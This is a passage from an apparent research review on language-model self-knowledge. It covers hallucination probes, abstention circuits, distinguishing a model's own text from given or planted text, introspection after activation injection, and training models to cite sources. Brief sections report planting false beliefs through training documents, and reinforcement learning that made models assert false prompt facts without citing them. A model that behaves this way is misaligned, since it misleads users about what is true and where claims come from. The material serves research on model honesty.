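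To do so they blocked attention from the name, so that nothing the model had associated with that person could reach the point where it forms its answer. They then compared the model's probabilities before (*P*) and after (*Q*) by a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M_i = \frac{P_i + Q_i}{2}.$$

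The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 0.69 if they have no answer in common. In an invented example, a model gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.7 as Obama's birthplace, but only 0.1 when it cannot use his name. If all other answers are counted as one, the divergence is about 0.2. For Brenda Johnston, whom the model doesn't know, it might give "Portland" a probability of 0.10 with her name and 0.08 without it. The divergence is about 0.0006, because "Portland" was only a plausible American city and depended little on her name.

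Cheang and colleagues called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if its divergence exceeded the average for correct answers, and an unassociated one otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors, so associated errors made up 16% of all errors. The true share could well be higher. Many correct answers must fall below the average, so an error just below it may also come from a real association.

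The associated errors looked like correct answers at every stage the researchers examined. The vectors for the person's name were about as large as they were for correct answers, about as much information flowed from the name to the answer, and the model concentrated its probability on few alternatives. Unassociated errors had smaller name vectors and less information flowing from them, and their final vectors were close together whoever the question was about. Part of this difference follows from how the errors were sorted, because the sorting already used attention. The results for the name vectors and the final vectors are more independent evidence.

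The researchers then tried to tell each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA:

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Activations at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the person (Wikipedia page views) | 0.87 | 0.48 |
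| Agreement among five answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

A check could catch most unassociated errors with any of these signals, including the subject's popularity, which comes from outside the model. Good probes do only slightly better than page views, which suggests that much of what they detect is familiarity. The model's confidence in its answer did not help detect associated errors. In Mistral, these errors had, if anything, slightly higher probabilities than correct answers (0.46).

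The best probe still reached 0.69 on associated errors in LLaMA and 0.63 in Mistral. This is weak but clearly better than chance, so the model's internal states differ somewhat between correct answers and these errors. A check based on this probe would have to reject many correct answers to catch most of the errors.

Cheang and colleagues also tested whether training could make a model act on the signal. They trained LLaMA to decline 1,000 questions on which it had made unassociated errors, while keeping its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. Among questions not used in training, it declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It declined questions it had answered correctly about as often (29.5%) as those that had led to associated errors.

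Training the model directly on associated errors raised its refusal rate for them only to 33%. The researchers explain that unassociated errors resemble one another internally, so the model can learn a rule that covers new ones, whereas each associated error resembles the facts about its own subject. They used short training runs that adjusted a small set of added weights. More thorough training might do better, but it would still have to rely on whatever small difference exists between these errors and correct answers.

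### When models answer despite the signal

A model can also have a usable signal and still answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied this in ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before a model writes its first token, every possible token has a score. The researchers compiled a set *A* of tokens that typically begin a reply such as "I don't know", put the rest in a set *C*, and compared the best score in each:

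$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in C} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in A} z_t(x).$$

Here $z_t(x)$ is the score of token *t* after question *x*. If the margin Δ is zero or more, the model leans towards answering, and otherwise towards declining. On one question with no answer, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters had a margin of 3.25, so its most likely way of starting an answer was about 26 times ($e^{3.25}$) as probable as its most likely way of declining. The sign of the margin matched what the models then wrote in 97.6% of cases.

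The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.81, ranging from 0.64 to 0.91 across models and tests. But it favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, with rates ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

To find which parts of a model produce the margin, Nguyen and colleagues gave each attention head and MLP a setting between 0 (off) and 1 (on). They chose settings that raised the margin on answerable questions and lowered it on unanswerable ones. Then they pushed every setting towards 1, and in a separate run towards 0. Parts that stayed on when pushed towards 0 promote answering, and parts that stayed off when pushed towards 1 promote declining. The researchers call all these parts together the commit-abstain circuit, which typically contains about 5% of a model's heads and MLPs.

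The parts that promote answering generally come before those that promote declining. The margin tends to build in favour of an answer over roughly the first 80% of the layers, even when the model ends up declining, and is corrected only after that. The correction is also weaker. Making the answering parts ten times as strong almost eliminated unnecessary refusals, but making the declining parts a thousand times as strong still left many unanswerable questions answered.

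This looks like a recall process followed by a check that is too weak, but one experiment does not fully fit that explanation. Removing the parts of the models that push towards an answer made them answer more often rather than less, and the AUROC of the margin fell by 0.17 on average. Those parts seem to carry much of the information about whether a question has an answer, so the tendency to answer and the evidence for declining are not cleanly separate.

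The information still supported a better decision about whether the model should answer. A small network trained to read the contributions of the circuit's parts decided correctly 81.4% of the time, a gain of 12.2 percentage points over using the model's own margin. On two unfamiliar sets of questions, it gained about 7 points. A rival probe that reads ordinary activations gained about 10 points on the original tests, so most of the improvement comes from training a probe on the model's internal activity, and knowledge of the circuit adds a little more.

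Most of the 12.2-point gain also came from fewer unnecessary refusals, which fell from 32% to 13% of answerable questions. The reported accuracies imply that attempts to answer unanswerable questions fell only slightly, from roughly 30% to 25% of those questions, so truthfulness improved less than the overall gain would suggest.

More importantly, an unanswerable question differs from one whose answer the model does not know. The tests used questions that have no definite answer, passages that omit the answer, and problems with a necessary document removed. A careful reader could spot these cases from the question and the text. But an obscure person's birthday has a definite answer, and nothing in the question shows whether a particular model has learned it. Nguyen and colleagues exclude wrong answers to answerable questions from their claims. Their results therefore do not show that a model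 has information it is ignoring when it answers "Chicago", although they do show that models can fail to act on information they have, as Moscovitch's patient HW did when he noticed that his story was odd and believed it anyway.

### Facts that are stored but hard to reach

A model may answer wrongly because it lacks the fact, because it has a misleading association, or because it has stored the right answer but fails to produce it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built a test called WikiProfile to separate missing facts from inaccessible ones. They tested 13 models with ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

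A model counted as having encoded a fact if it could use the original passage, cut off just before the answer, to do either of two tasks: continue the passage or answer a question about it. The passage was typically about 100 words long, and the model had to get more than half of its gradable attempts right on at least one task. To count as knowing the fact, the model had to pass four questions without the passage, two in each direction and in different wordings. For example, it had to say both where Oasis played their first gig (the Boardwalk club) and which band played its first gig there.

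The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but they could not recall 25% to 33% of them without thinking, meaning without writing out intermediate reasoning before answering. With thinking, the share they could not recall fell to 11% or 12%. In models built to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most about 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Thinking therefore seems mostly to help models find what they have stored.

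Part of the gap between encoding and knowledge comes from the definitions, since encoding requires one success and knowledge requires four. A long passage also narrows down the answer, though Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that a model could guess from it. Neither point easily explains why the gap is much wider for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. It could directly recall 85% of the encoded popular facts but only 63% of the encoded obscure ones.

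The most promising result for a check is that a model can recognise an answer it has trouble producing, just as people recognise more than they can recall. Models were worse at naming the band from the club than the club from the band, but the reverse questions were no harder when models could choose from four options. A check that compared several candidate answers could use this ability, provided the right answer was among them.

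WikiProfile does not show whether a model can tell when its recall is about to fail. The researchers told the models to reply with only the answer, and the models rarely declined, so their failures were mostly false statements. Calderon and colleagues point out that to decide when to think longer, a model must recognise when direct recall is not enough. A model could use the same ability to decide when to decline, which would avoid a false answer. But when a fact is stored and direct recall fails, thinking longer may be a better use of that ability, because it can produce the true answer.

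### Which errors a check could catch

How much a check would help depends on the mix of questions. For the least popular people in Cheang and colleagues' test, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most popular people, 52% were correct, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors. If the refusal rates from their first training experiment also held for the most popular group, the trained model would respond to 100 questions with about 37 correct answers, 6 unassociated errors and 10 associated errors, and decline the other 47. The share of correct answers among those it gave would rise from 52% to 69%, but it would lose 15 correct answers, and most of the remaining errors would be associated errors.

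A check that uses only a model's own activations could therefore stop most invented answers about unfamiliar people, books or places. It could also catch some answers to unanswerable questions. It would do little about false answers that the model strongly associates with a familiar subject. To catch those, the check would need other evidence, such as a document, or the model would have to generate its answer differently, for instance by thinking first.

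Most of this evidence comes from small models. Nearly all the probed models had between 2 and 14 billion parameters, although Nguyen and colleagues found similar gains at 27 and 35 billion. WikiProfile included much stronger models, but tested only their answers. Larger models may have a better signal, since Kadavath and colleagues found that self-assessment improved with size, and the circuit study found that the margin usually did too within each model family. But larger models also recognise more subjects, so a larger share of their errors may concern familiar subjects. Many wrong answers from leading models also passed Kalai and colleagues' consistency check. Some may have been unassociated guesses that happened to recur, but the result gives no reason to expect associated errors to disappear as models grow.

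## Whether models can tell their own text from text they were given

For a language model, the closest equivalent to human reality monitoring is distinguishing text it was given from text it wrote. A model has an advantage over people because the conversation, including its own replies, normally stays in its context (the text it can draw on while answering), with markers showing whether each message came from the user or the assistant. Even so, many models do badly at this task.

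### A memory test borrowed from psychology

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave six open models a version of the word-pair test that psychologists use with people. In half of the trials, the model received both words of a pair from a DRM list and had to copy the second. In the other half, it received only the first word and had to fill in a blank for the second. It then had to label the second word "external" (given) or "internal" (its own) and rate its confidence from 1 to 6. Four of the models were versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters. The other two were Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, and the larger Llama 4.

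When the question came straight after each pair, all six models identified their own words 100% of the time. Accuracy on given words varied more, and one small Gemma model got only 48% right in one version of the test. Many of these errors began earlier, when a model wrote a different word instead of copying the given one, so it was arguably right if it then called that word its own.

In a second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before the source questions began. Each question showed only the first word of a pair and asked where the second word had come from. In some runs, the models were told whether each answer was correct.

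| | Given words correct | Own words correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |

Without feedback, the models attributed 62% of their own words to the user. But they also attributed 76% of the given words to the user, so they mostly answered "external" whatever the truth. Psychologists separate such a bias from a real ability to discriminate with the measure

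$$d' = z(H) - z(F).$$

Here *H* is the share of its own words that a model labels as its own, and *F* is the share of the words it was given that it labels as its own. The function *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. If the two shares are equal, *d′* is 0. The averages without feedback give −0.293 − (−0.717), or about 0.42, which is weak. Much of that comes from Llama 3.3, which scored about 2.0 after 10 pairs and 1.6 after 20, whereas most of the other models scored close to 0. One Gemma model attributed all its own words to the user in 376 of 400 runs.

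Ranjan and colleagues interpret the advantage for given words as support for the source monitoring framework, which holds that perceived items leave richer detail in memory. This explanation could be right for Llama 3.3, but a model with a *d′* of 0 is not using any such detail. It labels given words correctly only because it usually answers "external".

On average, feedback removed this bias without improving discrimination, as the last column of the table shows. Its effects on individual models differed widely. Llama 3.3 improved slightly after 10 pairs, to 2.3. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma fell to −0.95, meaning it systematically gave the wrong answer. It must still have had some information about the source, but feedback led it to reverse the labels. Feedback also almost quadrupled the odds of miscopying a given word.

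The models' confidence did not help identify their errors. In the second experiment, their average confidence in correct and incorrect judgements differed by 0.001 points on the six-point scale. Models without feedback were 0.06 points more confident when they were right, while models with feedback were very slightly less confident when they were right. Participants in the mall study, by contrast, rated their false memories as much less clear than their true ones.

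People who take similar word-pair tests score well above chance but far from perfectly, and like the models, they are biased towards answering "external". The causes seem to differ, since people make more errors with closely related words, which take little effort to imagine, while relatedness made almost no difference to the models' source judgements. Unlike people, a model can also in principle check whether the user's message contained a word or a blank.

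Ranjan and colleagues left the limit on context length at the software's default, so the software may have cut off the earliest pairs in longer runs, leaving the models unable to look back at them. Llama 3.3's good results suggest that this was not the main problem, unless its default limit was higher. All six models are also well behind the best current ones.

### What role markers contribute

The markers in a conversation are the most direct evidence of who wrote what. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested how 25 open models use these markers. The researchers placed each of 150 short, neutral texts in an assistant message, a user message and a system message (which normally holds the developer's instructions). The text was identical each time, so any difference in how a model processed it came from the message's role.

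They then measured the distance *D* between a model's activations for each pair of versions and calculated

$$R_A = \frac{D_{US}}{(D_{AU} + D_{AS})/2},$$

where *A*, *U* and *S* stand for assistant, user and system. If the user and system versions are close together and the assistant version is far from both, the ratio is low. By a test based on this ratio, 13 of the 25 models marked messages in their own role internally.

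Only seven models, all among those 13, could also say which messages were theirs. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for assistant messages and at most 0.07 for others. Li and colleagues then edited the mark in six of the seven. They replaced an assistant message's values along a few directions in each layer with the values the same text had as a user message. After this edit, the models almost never claimed the message. The reverse edit made all six claim user messages more often, though some only slightly.

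So six models had the mark but did not use it to answer the question, much as models can have a signal that a question has no answer and still try to answer it. The mark alone would not solve the word-pair test either, because a model writes the second word in its own reply whether it copies or invents it. The model also has to check what the user's message contained.

Without a clear boundary between messages, a model can use information but misidentify whose it is. In *Mine or Yours?*, Xu (2026) let one copy of a small model directly read another copy's stored internal data, at the same positions as its own. In about half of its answers, the first copy gave the other's assigned priority as its own, although the data named the owner. It never made this mistake when the other copy sent a signed text message.

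### Planted words and earlier activations

A role marker can also be wrong. Some systems let a user or developer write part of the assistant's reply, called a prefill. The marker then labels this text as the assistant's although the model did not generate it, so the model needs other evidence to detect the prefill.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could tell their own text from text they were given. Each model saw a sentence and a request for the word that came to mind. Lindsey filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply, then asked whether the model had meant to say it or it was an accident. The models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

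Lindsey then repeated the test while changing the model's activations:

1. To get a pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words.
2. Lindsey added this pattern to the activations at the sentence, which came before the planted word.
3. The model then had to say, as before, whether it had meant to say "bread".

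Claude Opus 4.1 now called the planted word an accident less often. Sometimes it claimed the word as its own and made up a reason it had come to mind.

A model could judge whether a planted word was its own by rereading the conversation and working out afresh whether it would have given that reply. It could also refer back to what it had already computed, including its prediction of the reply. Adding the pattern changed the model's judgement even though the words of the conversation stayed the same, so the model must have relied at least partly on its earlier activations.

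Three controls support this. Adding the pattern for an unrelated word did not have the same effect, so a disturbance alone was not enough. Adding the "bread" pattern after the planted word did not have the effect either, so the timing mattered. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, to make sure the pattern had not overwritten it.

Lindsey suggests that a simple consistency check might explain this, comparing the word in the reply with what the earlier activations made likely. The result therefore does not show that the model stores a plan and looks it up. Such a check has the same weakness as human source monitoring, since a false trace can lead a model or a person to claim words they did not produce.

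Lindsey also notes that each experiment used only one or a few prompts, that training never includes added patterns, and that the pattern for "bread" may also represent other things in the model. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 directly whether it detected an added concept, it succeeded only about 20% of the time at the best setting. That ability depended most on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, whereas the effect on planted words peaked just over halfway through. The model probably has several narrow mechanisms and no general ability to inspect itself.

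Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found related evidence in an open 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They added a concept during the first exchange of a conversation, removed it, and then asked the model whether anyone had added one. When the prompt explained how a model might detect this, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% if a concept had been added and 0.8% if not. Without the explanation, adding a concept barely changed the probability, although the later layers contained a clear signal of it that faded just before the output. The same explanation made a Llama model less accurate, so the result depends heavily on the model and the prompt.

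G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, used activations from real prompts instead of artificial patterns. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to "think of a food" and planted an opening about haggis in its response. When asked, the model usually reported that someone else had written the opening. They then replaced its stored data for the original prompt with data from a prompt that asked it to describe haggis. After this change, the model accepted the opening as its own, even if they made the change after it had finished its answer. Across five topics, the probability that the model reported a planted opening was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the change. It fell to below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth.

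G. and Lindsey conclude that the model compares its answer with an intention it stored while reading the question. But the replacement data also contained the other question, so the model may instead have compared an answer about haggis with what now looked like a request for haggis. Lindsey's experiment is better evidence on this point because the model could still read the original sentence.

In more ordinary tests, models also rely on cruder clues. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of planted text that went against its usual preferences, with no false alarms. Unfamiliar style and leftover formatting made detection easier. Models rarely mentioned planted text unless asked.

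### Lower uncertainty about a model's own text

A model may also process its own text differently when nobody asks who wrote it. G. and Lindsey measured this by entropy, which shows how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v.$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability of token *v*. The entropy is 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely and about 0.06 if one of them has a probability of 99%.

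G. and Lindsey report that post-trained models have three to four times lower entropy on their own text than on other text. Some of their comparisons also change the subject and format, such as one in which Llama had a median entropy of 0.02 on its own chat replies and 1.74 on web pages. For a fairer test, they had five models answer the same 20 questions and then had each model read all the answers as if they were its own. Every model had the lowest entropy on the answers it had written. The gap was 0.1 to 0.4 in models with about 70 billion parameters but close to zero in those with about 2 billion, so the large ratio does not hold at every size.

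Part of the explanation is surprise. A token's surprise is −ln *p*, the same quantity as the penalty in training, and on average it equals the entropy of the prediction when the model samples its own text. G. and Lindsey found that a token with surprise *S* changes the entropy of the next prediction roughly as follows:

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta.$$

Because *a* is positive, the model becomes less certain about what comes next after a token that is more surprising than expected, and more certain after one that is less surprising than expected. In a chat, β is clearly negative, so entropy falls even after a token that is exactly as surprising as expected. Strengthening the model's internal representation of surprise also raised the model's entropy, so the representation affects the output.

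This kind of self-recognition may therefore be closer to familiarity than to a judgement of authorship. A model's own text consists largely of words to which it assigned high probability, and it might respond in much the same way to other text that it predicts equally well.

The model uses a different mechanism when it has to say whether someone planted its opening. G. and Lindsey split the effect of the haggis replacement into a part along the directions for surprise and entropy, and a remainder. The first part alone did not change the model's answer, while the remainder alone reproduced the whole effect. Training a model to give better reports about what it wrote might therefore leave its automatic response to its own text unchanged, and changing that response might not affect the reports.

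### Self-recognition as a by-product of training

The base version of Llama showed no drop in entropy on text by its post-trained version, and the base version of OLMo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, showed essentially none on its own text. Using the versions that OLMo's developers published from each stage of post-training, G. and Lindsey found that the effect first appeared after training on example replies, but only for text in the assistant's turn. After training on pairs of better and worse replies, it extended to the same text elsewhere. The final stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers, widened the gap.

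These are ordinary ways to make a more useful assistant. None of them requires the model to identify its own text, yet post-training seems to produce some self-recognition anyway. G. and Lindsey do not know why, but they suggest that training on assistant replies makes a model more confident about such text, which makes its own words less surprising and so lowers its entropy further.

The ability to detect added concepts also comes from post-training, though from a different stage. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that, after training on example replies, a closely related OLMo model could not tell trials with an added concept from trials without one. It could after training on pairs of better and worse replies, and the pairs did not have to be about any particular subject.

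Training can strengthen this ability considerably. The researchers trained one small addition to the activations of Gemma 3 27B, which raised detection of concepts outside the training set by 75 percentage points without adding false alarms. This supports the separate-check view, because it shows that a small change can make a model much better at monitoring its own internal state. But an artificial disturbance is easier to define and label than a false belief, and the experiment did not test whether the model became better at noticing its factual errors.

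### Why "I wrote this" does not mean "this is true"

Reality monitoring helps people stay truthful because things they perceived usually happened and things they imagined often did not. A model that answers from its weights cannot use this contrast, because it generates both its true and its false answers. Even a perfect judge of authorship would label both "Honolulu" and "Chicago" as the model's own words. Text from a user or a document can also be false.

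Self-recognition could even make some errors worse. If a model becomes more certain when it reads its own text, it may elaborate more confidently on a false statement it wrote itself. G. and Lindsey did not test this. Whether a model identifies work as its own can also depend on the work's quality. Wang and colleagues found that some models were more likely to identify programming work as their own if it had succeeded.

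Authorship matters when a model could mistake its own guess for evidence. Suppose a user asks for help with a form but does not say when they moved house, and the model fills in 2021 as a plausible year. Twenty messages later it writes, "As you told me, you moved in 2021." The user never said this, so the statement is false even if the date is right, and the model now has less reason to check the date.

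Suppose 95% of what users say about themselves is true, 50% of a model's guesses about them are true, and a conversation contains equally many of each. A model that always knew the source could rely on what the user said and check its own guesses. With the error rates that Ranjan and colleagues found without feedback, 75% of the statements it attributed to the user would be true, as would 67% of those it attributed to itself, so these attributions would be of very little help in deciding what to check.

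Developers may not need to train a model to tell who wrote what in a conversation. The program that runs the conversation already records who sent each message, and could search that record before the model writes "as you told me". The record does not cover what the model learned in training.

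## Whether models can be trained to know where their facts came from

Training leaves a model with no link between a fact, such as Obama's birthplace, and the documents that taught it. The finished weights are the starting values plus the sum of the small changes that each batch of documents caused:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta\theta_t.$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the weights before training and $\Delta\theta_t$ is the change at step *t*. Nobody can recover the separate changes from the sum alone. The training penalty doesn't help either, because it encourages the model to remember a source only when the text names one. According to *NanoKnow* (2026), how to find where in the training data a model learned a fact is an open research question.

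Human memories usually carry no source labels either, but people can infer a memory's source from the features they recall with it. A model could do the same if its activations contain such features, or developers could supply source labels.

### Telling the prompt from the weights

The simplest judgement about the source of a fact is whether it came from the prompt or from the weights. To find out whether activations show this, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, needed answers with only one possible source. They built a dataset called AttriWiki from Wikipedia passages, for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

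1. Another model picked up to three names from each passage, such as a person or a town.
2. The researchers tested in three ways whether the target model could supply each name without the passage. If it succeeded even once, they counted the name as known.
3. They removed every mention of a known name, so that the model had to supply it from its weights. They left an unknown name in place and removed a different one, so that the model had to read the answer.
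4. They added a cue such as "The town is called" and recorded the activations while the model completed it.

They then trained probes to tell the two kinds of answer apart, and scored them by macro-F1. For each kind, this measure combines the share of the probe's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, then averages the results for the two kinds. A perfect probe scores 1, and tossing a coin scores about 0.5. The best probes reached 0.96. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages scored about 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording helped distinguish the two kinds, but much less than the activations did.

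Models made more errors when they used the wrong source. When a model needed its own knowledge but relied on an irrelevant passage, the error rate rose by up to about 70%, which would turn a rate of 20% into 34%. When the passage contained the answer but the model relied on memory, the error rate rose by about 30%. Using the right source did not guarantee a right answer, since a model that correctly relies on its weights can still recall a wrong answer, such as "Chicago".

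It is less clear what the probes detect. In AttriWiki, the prompt contains the answer only when the model has to read it there, so a probe could learn to detect whether the prompt contains the answer rather than whether the model used it. When the model knew the fact and the passage was unrelated, the probe still attributed 92% of answers to the model's weights, so it does not respond merely to the presence of a passage. But a simple linear probe's score fell to 0.72 when the unrelated passage happened to contain the words of the answer.

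Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, gave four models a one-sentence document and a simple question, then asked whether the answer had come from the document or from the model's own knowledge. Given a document stating that the capital of France is Tokyo, a model would answer "Tokyo" and name the document as its source. Removing or replacing the document after the model had answered, but before it was asked about the source, never changed the source it named. The researchers also replaced the data that the model had stored while processing the question and answer with data from a run that had used the other source. This changed the source it named every time, although the wording of the question and answer stayed the same.

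The models therefore identified the source from a trace left over from answering, not by rereading the document. This trace is closer to a source label than anything people seem to have, but it distinguishes only two sources and does not identify which training document a fact came from. As with AttriWiki, it may also record what evidence was available rather than what the model used. Afendulev and colleagues kept only runs in which the model had named the expected source, so they did not measure how often models report the source correctly in ordinary use.

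Training can also make a model stop mentioning its source. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), reinforcement learning led models from three families to assert false facts from the prompt without citing it. They did so for 74% to 100% of the false facts from two public datasets, which included the claim that Harriet Tubman was born in Barnstable.

Neither the probes nor the models' own reports show whether a model met a particular document in training. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, looked for a sign of this with a method modelled on human reality monitoring. They measured how adding a document to the prompt shifts a model's activations:

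$$s_\ell = (h_\ell^{\text{with}} - h_\ell^{\text{without}}) \cdot v_\ell.$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation vector in layer $\ell$, with or without the document, and $v_\ell$ is the direction in which such shifts vary most. A classifier that relied almost entirely on these scores separated documents the models had seen in training from others with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.95, depending on the model. Methods based on the probability a model assigned to the text reached at most 0.60. The passages seen in training came from Wikipedia before March 2017 and the others from after February 2018, so some of the difference may reflect their age. The signal also collapsed on another benchmark, which Yu and colleagues consider confounded. They stress that the method does not identify the source of any single answer, since a model may have seen a document in training and still take the answer from its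 prompt.

### Teaching a model to cite its training documents

The first proposal for supplying labels came from Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*. They tested it on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and 100,000 synthetic documents:

1. Each document contained facts about two to four fictional people, and each fact appeared in only one document. The document's identifier came from the people's surnames. One about Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston became "bro-goo-aus-joh".
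2. The researchers inserted the identifiers into the documents and continued the model's training on them. The model now had to predict the identifier as well as the text, so the usual penalty rewarded it for linking the two.
3. They trained the model on questions about half of the documents, with answers that ended in the right identifier.
4. They tested it on questions about the other half, and allowed it to produce only identifiers that existed.

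When the identifier appeared only once, at the start or end of a document, the model could not cite documents left out of the question training. It had probably linked the identifier to the whole document, whereas a question supplies only one fact. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the new questions correctly and cited the right document for 47.3% of those answers, so only about 42% of questions got both a right answer and a right source.

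Repeating the document identifiers lengthened the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. A second method added less text by placing the identifier only once, at the end of the document, and trained the model to recite the rest of the document before giving the identifier. Both methods needed several copies of each document, with the sentences in a different order in each copy. Repeating a fact across different documents improved the model's answers but not its citations.

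Real documents are longer, overlap more and put the same fact in different words. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used Wikipedia, web pages, scientific papers and new fictional documents as sources, with titles as identifiers. Simply adding the title to each stretch of text worked badly. The paper's alternative, active indexing, also trains on synthetic questions that link documents and their contents in both directions. Some questions name a document and ask what it contains, while others combine passages from several documents and require an answer that cites each one. The synthetic data added 2.75 billion tokens to the original 390 million.

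The table gives the percentage of citations that were right for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and for GPT-4.1 with a few examples in its prompt:

| Source of the facts | Titles added | Active indexing | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1 | 30.9 | 23.0 |
| Web pages | 8.9 | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| Scientific papers | 2.4 | 32.6 | 0.0 |
| New fictional documents | 2.4 | 24.4 | not tested |

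The comparison puts GPT-4.1 at a disadvantage because the researchers could not restrict it to real titles, and they had a model make up titles for web pages that lacked good ones. Wikipedia is easier because its titles usually name the subject in question, so a model can guess them. But guessing does not explain all of the improvement. In a test on the fictional documents alone, the trained model still cited correctly about 40% of the time when many other titles resembled the answer more closely than the right one.

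That test also showed that a model can learn to match a title to a document's text without being able to cite that title reliably for its own answers. When titles were only added, the model could name a document from its full text 27% of the time, and from its own answer to a question 8% of the time. More repetition raised naming from the full text to 75% but lowered naming from an answer to 6%. Active indexing raised them to 95% and 54%. Citations kept improving as synthetic text was increased to 16 times the original, the largest amount tested, so the method may be able to improve on the modest results in the table.

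### Web addresses in the training text

A simpler change is to show the model where each document comes from without training it to recall the source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the website's address, such as Wikipedia's, before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched the average test score of an ordinary one trained on 50% more text. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 35.2 to 38.5, compared with 37.8 for the model trained on more text. Each figure comes from a single training run.

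The addresses also affected how the model answered. It scored 60.9% on a test of common sense when the question followed the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when it followed the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The model had evidently learned that different sites contain different kinds of text. Invented addresses worked too, and scrambled ones could replace real ones in training, so the main benefit seems to come from grouping documents by source.

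Other experiments agree only in part. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that training on 60 billion tokens with web addresses matched ordinary training on 100 billion. Labels for topic or quality did not speed up training, however, although Gao and colleagues had found topic labels useful. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), which used artificial grammars, found that labels made models worse at inferring the kind of document from a short piece of text, because a model always given the label gains less from learning the clues in the text.

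None of this training teaches a model to cite sources. Gao and colleagues did not penalize the model for failing to predict the addresses, so it learned what to expect from a source but not how to identify the source of a fact, which citing requires. Huang and colleagues also note that putting source hints before a document does not teach a model to cite it.

### Knowing a source and giving it the right weight

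Provenance makes a model more truthful only if the model relies more on good sources than on bad ones. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), models trained on false documents adopted the false beliefs even when a disclaimer labeled the contents false, although the disclaimer weakened the effect. The same models easily spotted the disclaimer when asked whether the documents were trustworthy. Models did not adopt the false beliefs when they were trained with instructions to pretend that the contents were true. A label can therefore change what a model learns, but apparently only if it changes how the model treats the text during training.

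Models also give little weight to the reliability of sources in their prompts. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.09 between reference ratings of the sources and how far models changed their judgements. When models rated the sources themselves first, their ratings correlated at 0.41 with the reference ratings, and their changes of judgement correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings. The models partly acted on their own view of a source, but that view was often wrong. Bigger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones but no better at weighing sources.

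### Labels, a judge or a discriminator

To learn source labels along with its facts, a model needs documents with stable identifiers, many rewordings of each fact and practice questions with known sources. Khalifa and colleagues suggest saving money by labelling only sources known to be reliable. The obvious failure is an invented citation. Huang and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which chatbots invented 86% or more of their references. Restricting a model to real titles prevents this, but the model can still choose the wrong title. About two thirds of the trained model's citations for scientific questions did not match the reference paper, although some of the cited papers may also have contained the answer.

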